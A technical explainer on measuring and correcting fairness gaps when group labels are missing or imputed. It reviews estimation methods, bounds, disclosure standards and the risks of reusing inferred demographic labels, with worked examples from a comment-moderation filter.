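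The confusion matrix with a single set of error rates is by far the most precise method in Case A. It is precise because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the filter's decisions, and the website has to check that assumption before relying on it.

### Correcting without any true labels

Zhu and colleagues argue that an analyst can compare three attribute classifiers to estimate the error rates without annotations. They also claim that weak classifiers are good enough for this and protect people's privacy.

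Suppose three classifiers have the same sensitivity and the same specificity, and make independent errors within each true group. The unknowns are then the sensitivity, the specificity and the group's size. Counting the records that get zero, one, two or three votes for membership gives three independent equations. If each classifier also does better than chance, the equations have one sensible solution. The analyst can solve them separately for removed and kept comments and use the resulting error rates in the confusion-matrix formula.

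The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. If the three classifiers are copies of one another, they always agree, and the equations give a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. The method then makes no correction, however bad the classifiers are. Even three classifiers that work differently, such as a word list, a trained classifier and a language model, might all miss the same indirect reference to Muslims.

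Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data with three classifiers that infer race from names, with an average accuracy of 68.85%. All three use the same names, so a misleading surname can cause all of them to make an error. Across seven audited models, the uncorrected estimates of the gap in selection rates were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap. Correcting with one set of error rates reduced this to between 11% and 31%, while using separate rates for each outcome left errors of 15% to 45%. These remaining errors are large, given that the method should in theory have zero error when its assumptions hold.

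The researchers also audited a smile-detection model using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They had only one real gender classifier and simulated the other two by adding noise in a way meant to satisfy the independence assumption, so this is a weak test of whether separately built classifiers would satisfy it. Even in this setup, correcting with a single set of error rates sometimes made the estimates worse. With the least noise, it raised the error in the estimated selection-rate gap from 7% to 21%, while correcting with separate rates reduced it to 5%.

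Zhu and colleagues' formal privacy guarantee requires every person to have at least a certain chance of getting the wrong label. A classifier with low average accuracy doesn't meet this condition if it is nearly certain about people with distinctive names. The analyst can meet it by randomly flipping labels. If 40% of labels are wrong at random and a group makes up half the population, a person labeled as a member has a 60% chance of being one. But the method needs three labels per person, and if all three indicate membership and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 77%. Anyone who also has the names or photographs can run a better classifier on them.

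### Bounds without linked labels

An analyst who has no annotations and can't defend any assumption about errors can still calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider the case where one dataset has decisions, surnames and addresses, another has surnames, addresses and race, and individuals can't be matched across the two. They prove that such data can't determine the gap except under unrealistically strong conditions, and show how to calculate the narrowest range that is certain to contain it.

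For a set of people with the same surname score, let q be the share who are Black and r the share whom the lender approves. The share who are both Black and approved must satisfy

max(0, q + r − 1) ≤ share Black and approved ≤ min(q, r)

In the earlier lender example, 80% of the first 1,000 applicants are Black and the lender approves 54%, so between 340 and 540 applicants are both Black and approved. In the second 1,000, 20% are Black and the lender approves 66%, so between 0 and 200 are both Black and approved. In total, the lender approves between 340 and 740 of the 1,000 Black applicants. It approves 1,200 people overall, so the White approval rate minus the Black approval rate could be anywhere from −28 to +52 percentage points.

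This range doesn't show which group the lender favours. Kallus and colleagues argue that reporting it is still more honest than reporting a single number, which would depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The range shrinks if the scores are closer to 0 or 1, or if the analyst can justify an extra assumption, for example that approval rates change only gradually with income. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, it shows that a gap exists.

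### Narrower bounds from a few true labels

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use a small labelled subset to obtain much narrower bounds. They compare two estimates of the gap. One is the weighted estimate described earlier. The other, the linear estimate, is the slope of a straight line fitted to outcomes and scores, which in the lender example gives the same answer as solving for the two groups' rates. If the scores are accurate probabilities, then with enough data

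weighted gap = true gap − C₁ / Var(membership)

linear gap = true gap + C₂ / Var(score)

C₁ is the average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same score. C₂ is the average covariance of score and outcome among people in the same group. If C₁ and C₂ have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

For the lender, the weighted gap is 7.2 points and the linear gap is 20. Suppose that among the labelled applicants, Black applicants do worse than White ones with the same surname score, and that within each race, people with a higher score for being Black do worse. Both covariances are then negative, so the true gap lies between 7.2 and 20 points. This range is less than a sixth as wide as the earlier one of −28 to +52. If the signs differ, the true gap lies outside the range between the two estimates, so they can't be used as bounds.

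The labelled subset only needs to show the signs of the two covariances. If a covariance is so close to zero that its sign is uncertain, the corresponding estimate is close to the true gap, so getting the sign wrong causes little error.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts voter turnout in six Southern states. In each state they used 150,000 voters, only 1,500 of whom had a race label. Allowing for sampling error, the bounds always contained the true gap between Black and other voters. Bounds from the method of Kallus and colleagues were on average 3.8 times as wide, consistently running from −50 to +50 points.

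But that is a weak baseline, since it uses no linked labels. The main comparison omits an estimate of the gap from the 1,500 labelled voters alone. If a quarter of them were Black, the standard error of a gap in predicted turnout would be at most about 3 percentage points. Analysts should therefore also calculate this estimate, which may be precise enough.

### Imputing outcomes instead of identities

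Sometimes the groups are known and the true outcomes are missing. A hospital may know its patients' race but have to pay doctors to read records and decide who has depression. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, introduce a method called Infairness for this situation. For each group, it estimates the true positive rate as

true positive rate = Σ (decision × m) / Σ m

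The decision is 1 if the audited model flags a patient and 0 otherwise, and m is the patient's estimated probability of having depression. The sums run over the group's patients without a doctor's label.

The analyst estimates m by fitting a separate model for each group to the labelled patients. Each fitted model must include the audited model's score and decision. The estimated probabilities are then right on average among flagged patients and among unflagged ones, even if the fitted models have the wrong form. Calibrating identity scores separately for removed and kept comments serves the same purpose.

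Gao and Gronsbell audited a depression classifier on hospital records from 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. None of the methods found a significant gap between White and non-White patients. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by at least 43.5% compared with using the labelled patients alone, which makes confidence intervals about 25% narrower.

In simulations, an older method that assumed a particular form for the scores was more precise but could be badly biased. In one simulation with 400 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same.

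### What breaks the corrections

Most of these methods estimate errors from the annotated subset, so they can fail if it differs from the other records. Suppose the website annotates removed comments at twice the rate of kept ones and doesn't weight them to correct for this. The false positive rate for comments about Muslims, calculated from the annotated subset alone, would then be 33% instead of 20%. The four-cell likelihood calculation would still give 20%, because random sampling within a cell doesn't change the share of its comments that mention Muslims.

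Prediction-powered inference needs weights when the labelled subset is unrepresentative. Kluger and colleagues' version accepts them, and also handles samples drawn by stratum or in clusters. Infairness needs weights too, unless the labelled people are a simple random sample or were drawn at random within each group. The signs in Elzayn and colleagues' method can also be wrong if the labelled people are unrepresentative.

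Drift, a change in the data since the annotation, causes similar errors. Suppose that after the raters finish, a bombing by separatists prompts 1,000 more harmless comments. None of them mention Muslims, but the filter removes them all and the classifier labels them all as mentioning Muslims. The classifier now puts 3,040 removed comments in the group instead of 2,040. With the old shares, the four-cell calculation gives a false positive rate of 26.5%, although the true rate is still 20%. A confusion matrix or a prediction-powered correction based on the old annotations would also be out of date. The old annotated subset alone would still give 20%, but only because the filter happens to treat comments about Muslims the same way as before.

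With too few annotated members, even a correct method becomes unreliable. If the website annotated 400 comments instead of 4,000, it would find about 20 that mention Muslims, four of them removed. It would probably find no removed comments that the classifier had missed, so the four-cell calculation would put their number at zero. The usual formulas for confidence intervals also work poorly with samples this small. Gao and Gronsbell ran a simulation with 100 labelled records, about 40 of them in the smaller group, and found that the intervals contained the true gap less often than they should, both with Infairness and with the labelled records alone.

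None of the methods that use annotations corrects the raters' mistakes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume that the annotations are correct, and note that modelling human and automated errors together would require further assumptions, because nobody observes the true labels. If the raters miss the same indirect mentions of Muslims that the classifier misses, the corrected estimate also leaves those comments out of the group.

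## Reporting the result and acting on it

A published gap can mislead even if every number in the report is correct. In Case B, the website could truthfully report a gap of 14.8 percentage points and labels that are almost 95% accurate, and most readers would not suspect that the true gap is 12 points.

The reader needs the classifier's error rates for removed and kept comments separately. Adding its overall sensitivity and specificity wouldn't help, since they are the same in Case A.

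The report should also say what the label means, how many records have human labels, how the website chose those records, how it turned scores into groups, and what the gap is without any imputed labels. Xin and colleagues advise treating an audit based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. That advice suits an audit that relies on BISG alone, but it is too cautious for one that corrects its estimate with a large random annotated subset.

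### The nine-field disclosure standard

Many audits compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one of them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine disclosures for such audits:

| Field | What the report states | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the audit could have recommended | Mistaking a change in the list of methods for a real effect |
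| 2. Criterion and margin | The selection rule, the accuracy loss it allows and how it breaks ties | Reading a recommendation without its rule |
| 3. Equivalence class | Which methods give identical predictions with the available labels | Mistaking a new name for a new model |
| 4. Seed floor | How much the same result varies between reruns with all labels present | Blaming missing labels for random variation |
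| 5. Realised availability | How many records actually have labels | Taking a claim about label coverage on trust |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether some groups lose more labels than others | Assuming that all groups lose labels equally |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and White men | Overlooking harm behind an improvement for race or sex alone |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-off group, beside that for everyone | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
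| 9. Worst-group identity | Which group is worst off, and how often this changes | Assuming that the same group is always worst off |

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits to report the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and results for combinations of sex and race.

None of the nine fields covers errors in imputed labels, so an audit that uses imputation needs the extra disclosures described above. Field 4 is also harder to fill in than the paper suggests, because an organisation with missing labels can't rerun its audit with a complete set of labels and would have to use its annotated subset.

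### How often the recommendation changes

The standard comes from an experiment that used American Community Survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment. The purpose of the audit was to choose between an ordinary model and four methods meant to make it fairer. Some of the race and sex labels were hidden from these methods to test whether the audit would still lead to the same choice. The results were always measured with the true labels, so the experiment shows how missing labels affect the choice of a model, but not how they distort a measured gap.

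Rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed its recommendation 53.8% of the time, even with every label present. Hiding labels changed the recommendation 37.3% of the time across 22,400 comparisons, so that rate alone is not evidence that the audit is sensitive to missing labels.

| Labels available | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| 80%, at random | 20.1% |
| 50%, at random | 29.5% |
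| 10%, at random | 42.2% |
| 10%, with the largest group four times as likely to keep its labels | 44.6% |
| None | 60.2% |
| All, with a different random seed | 53.8% |

The two kinds of change aren't fully comparable, because a new seed also drew different records, while hiding labels left the records the same. The experiment therefore shows only that hiding some labels mattered less than repeating the whole audit. If the reruns had used the same records, the baseline would have been lower, and some of the other rates might have exceeded it.

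Only the audit without any labels exceeded the baseline. Two of the methods, which reweight or mix records by group, have no effect without labels, so they produce the ordinary model. The audit broke the tie among these three identical models alphabetically, and the experiment counted the new name as a new recommendation. Treating the three models as one lowers the rate from 60.2% to 43.7%.

That correction probably goes too far. If the audit recommends a reweighted model when it has labels and the ordinary model when it doesn't, the organisation ends up with a different model, but the corrected rate counts this as no change.

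### When a smaller gap helps nobody

Fields 7 to 9 matter most for threshold optimisation, which sets a different decision threshold for each group to equalise their true and false positive rates. In the experiment, it narrowed the gap between combined race and sex groups by 8.7 points on average but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. This is called levelling down, where the groups become more equal because the model gets worse for everyone.

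Threshold optimisation often narrowed a gap for race or sex alone. In 94.2% of these cases, it also widened a gap between combined groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-off combined group. Two ordinary models that differed only in their random seed showed this pattern 55.0% of the time. The audit's rule allowed an accuracy loss of at most one point, which excluded nearly all of the threshold-optimised models. Among the 256 remaining cases, the rate was 61.7%, too close to 55.0% to show a difference.

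The worst-off group also changed more often than chance would explain. It differed from the ordinary model's worst-off group in 73.4% of the cases where accuracy for that group had fallen, compared with 58.4% between reruns of the ordinary model. A report that names only one worst-off group may therefore direct attention to the wrong group.

### Making a model fairer with imputed labels

An organisation that finds a gap may want to use the same imputed labels to reduce it. Mislabelled people then get the adjustment meant for another group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* contains an example that can be retold with credit scores. Group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and group B's from 50 to 100, and the groups are the same size. The lender adjusts the scores so that both groups range from 25 to 100:

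adjusted score for A = 0.75 × score + 25

adjusted score for B = 1.5 × score − 50

With a cutoff of 62.5 on the adjusted score, the lender approves half of each group. If the lender has to infer the group from the original score, it assigns everyone above 50 to B, because they are more likely to belong to B. Members of A who score above 50 therefore get B's formula. The lender then approves only people with an original score of at least 75, which means a quarter of A and half of B. It would have approved the same people with no adjustment and a single cutoff of 75.

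This is an extreme case, because the inferred label adds nothing to the score. In *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, Wang and Singh (2025) tested how accurate the inferred labels need to be in practice. They used three datasets: the COMPAS records of 7,214 criminal defendants, 30,000 credit card customers, and 736 American politicians whose party a model predicted from their tweets. The group labels were race for the defendants and gender for the others.

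For the defendants and customers, the researchers flipped labels to simulate classifiers with accuracies from 0% to 100%. They either split the errors equally between the two groups or put most of them in one. For the politicians, they used three real gender classifiers. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 76.5%, and all three were more accurate for men.

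They then applied six algorithms at different stages:

| Stage | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Before training | Resampling and reweighting change how much each group counts. The disparate impact remover makes the groups' input data more alike. |
| During training | Adversarial debiasing penalises a model if a second model can infer the group from it. Exponentiated gradient reduction trains the model under a fairness constraint. |
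| After training | The threshold optimiser sets a threshold for each group. |

Wang and Singh measured fairness by dividing the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's, always using the true labels, so 1 means equal rates. When the algorithms used inferred labels that were about 75% accurate, every algorithm still improved this ratio on every dataset, and the models' balanced accuracy changed by no more than 2%. Label errors hurt the threshold optimiser and resampling most and the disparate impact remover least.

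For the politicians, the ratio was 0.52 without any algorithm. The best result was 0.73 with inferred labels and 0.94 with true ones, so inferred labels gave about half the improvement that true labels did. The 0.73 is still below 0.8, a common threshold for possible discrimination.

Wang and Singh recommend using inferred labels to improve fairness only if the labels are at least 75% accurate. This is a reasonable minimum, but meeting it doesn't guarantee a fairer model. Wang and Singh simulated errors that could depend on the group but not on the audited model's output, so they didn't test the problem in Case B. The test set of politicians also contained only about 150 people. An organisation without true labels couldn't calculate these ratios, so it would still need an annotated subset to check whether the new model is fairer.

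### When to leave labels blank

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, compared wrong labels directly with missing ones. Their method trains a model to keep information about a person's group out of the part it uses for prediction. If a label is missing, it leaves that record out of the fairness calculation but still learns the main task from it. They tested this on the CelebA photographs:

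| Group labels used in training | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 52.8 points |
| All correct | 18.3 points |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 points |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 points |
| 30% left blank | 28.0 points |
| 70% left blank | 46.5 points |

With 30% of the labels wrong, the method achieved nothing. With 30% left blank, it kept most of its benefit.

Whether to fill in missing labels therefore depends on how many there are. If 30% of the labels are missing and a classifier gets two thirds of them right, 10% of all the labels are wrong, and filling them in should leave the gap about the same. If 70% are missing and the classifier gets 86% of them right, 10% of all the labels are also wrong, but filling them in should reduce the gap from 46.5 points to about 28. These estimates assume random errors, as in the experiment, and a real classifier's errors could do more damage.

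Other recent results are mostly encouraging. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) keeps between 5% and 75% of the group labels, clusters similar records and gives each unlabelled record its cluster's most common label. This preserved a meaningful part of the fairness benefit, but less on two complex image datasets. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), balancing the training data by predicted gender cut a face classifier's gender gap by 44%. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which is about models that interpret medical images, proposes filling in missing labels with ready-made classifiers that predict sex, age and race from chest X-rays. However, it supports this proposal with the classifiers' accuracy, which doesn't guarantee a fairer model.

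Wu and colleagues found that training a deepfake detector directly on group labels from CLIP worked less well than their own method, which accounts for errors in the labels. Wang and Singh cite a 2021 study of ranking algorithms that advised against using inferred labels unless they are very accurate.

### Choosing among models

American lenders usually avoid training on race, even to reduce a gap, because they fear this would count as discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about what lenders do instead. Many lenders estimate race with BISG, test the finished model and then look for a less discriminatory one. Most remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

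Choosing the filter with the smallest measured gap can go wrong if the candidates' decisions relate to the labelling errors in different ways. In Case B, the filter's measured gap is 14.8 points and its true gap is 12. Another filter might have a true gap of 20 points but make decisions unrelated to the classifier's errors, as in Case A. Its measured gap would be only 9.6 points, so the website would replace its filter with a worse one. Searching thousands of candidates makes this mistake more likely. Before switching, the website should compare the two filters on annotated comments it did not use in the search.

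### What happens when someone reuses the labels

Imputed labels often stay in use after the audit they were made for. Wu and colleagues point out that the demographic labels in FF++, a dataset for deepfake detection, are inferred. A researcher who doesn't know this may treat them as true.

Suppose the website in Case B saves its raters' 4,000 labels and the classifier's 96,000 in one column. A year later, another team uses the column to test new classifiers. A perfect classifier would agree with all of the raters' labels but only 94.75% of the old classifier's, so its measured accuracy would be 95.0%. An exact copy of the old classifier would score 99.8%. The team would keep the old classifier, along with its tendency to label removed comments as mentioning Muslims.

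An audit that used the column would also get the gap wrong. It would estimate almost 15 points, with a 95% interval of less than one point either way, and nobody could correct the estimate without knowing which labels came from raters.

Someone could also use the labels to target people. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) aims to make models rely less on hidden signs of identity, but warns that methods for detecting these signs could help someone profile users. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) recommends using such proxies only to assess and promote fairness.

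The simplest safeguard is to record whether each label came from the person, a rater or a classifier. For imputed labels, the website should add the classifier's version and the date. For raters' labels, it should add the record's selection probability. Keeping scores instead of hard labels also helps, because the next user can see from a score of 0.55 that the classifier was unsure.

Arranging access to demographic data and test results is harder. Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study let only the testing team see demographic data. This keeps race out of the models, but some developers also couldn't see the test results, so they were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. One institution gives its developers an automatic tool that reports bias without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can run it so that they can't work out the underlying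 data.

Besides limiting runs, the tool should refuse to report results based on very few approvals or rejections. Otherwise, a developer could learn an applicant's group by testing a model that approves only that applicant and seeing which group's approval rate rises above zero.

Imputed labels also need an expiry date. The website can delete the individual scores once the audit is finished and keep the totals and error rates. If it needs the scores for repeated audits, they should expire when the filter or the classifier changes, or after a fixed period if neither does.

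Renewing them requires fresh annotation. In the earlier example of a bombing, 1,000 new comments made the old correction wrong. Of every 200 removed comments with the label "mentions Muslims", about 88 actually mentioned Muslims before the bombing, and about 59 did afterwards. Annotating 200 recent comments of this kind would probably be enough to notice the change.

### An example report for Case B

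This report uses the numbers that the website would find in a typical random sample of 4,000 comments.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the filter wrongly remove harmless comments more often if they mention Muslims? |
| Meaning of the label | The text mentions Muslims, according to raters who saw only the comment. The label does not describe the author. |
| Records | 100,000 harmless comments. Raters labelled 4,000, and a classifier labelled all of them. |
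| Sampling method | Simple random sample. Every comment had a 4% chance of selection, so no weights are necessary. |
| Mentions found by the classifier | 180 of 200 |
| Other comments wrongly included | 46 of 304 removed comments (15%) and 144 of 3,496 kept comments (4%) |
| Plug-in gap | 14.8 points (22.1% against 7.2%), not corrected for labelling errors |
| Corrected gap | 11.9 points (19.9% against 8.0%), 95% interval 7.4 to 16.4 |
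| Correction method | Share of real mentions estimated separately for each combination of filter decision and classifier label |
| Annotated-only gap | 12.0 points (20.0% against 8.0%), 95% interval 6.4 to 17.6 |
| Weak points | Only four annotated comments show how many removed mentions the classifier missed. The correction does not cover raters' mistakes. |
| Combined groups | Not measured |
| Permitted use | Reviewing and retesting the filter. No decisions about individual users. |
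| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the filter or classifier changes |

The website should put the corrected gap in its summary, because it allows for the classifier's errors and has a narrower interval than the annotated-only gap. The annotated-only gap lets a reader check that the finding doesn't depend on the classifier. This report gives no interval for the plug-in gap because the usual formula would give 14.0 to 15.7 points, which looks the most precise of the three but excludes the true gap.
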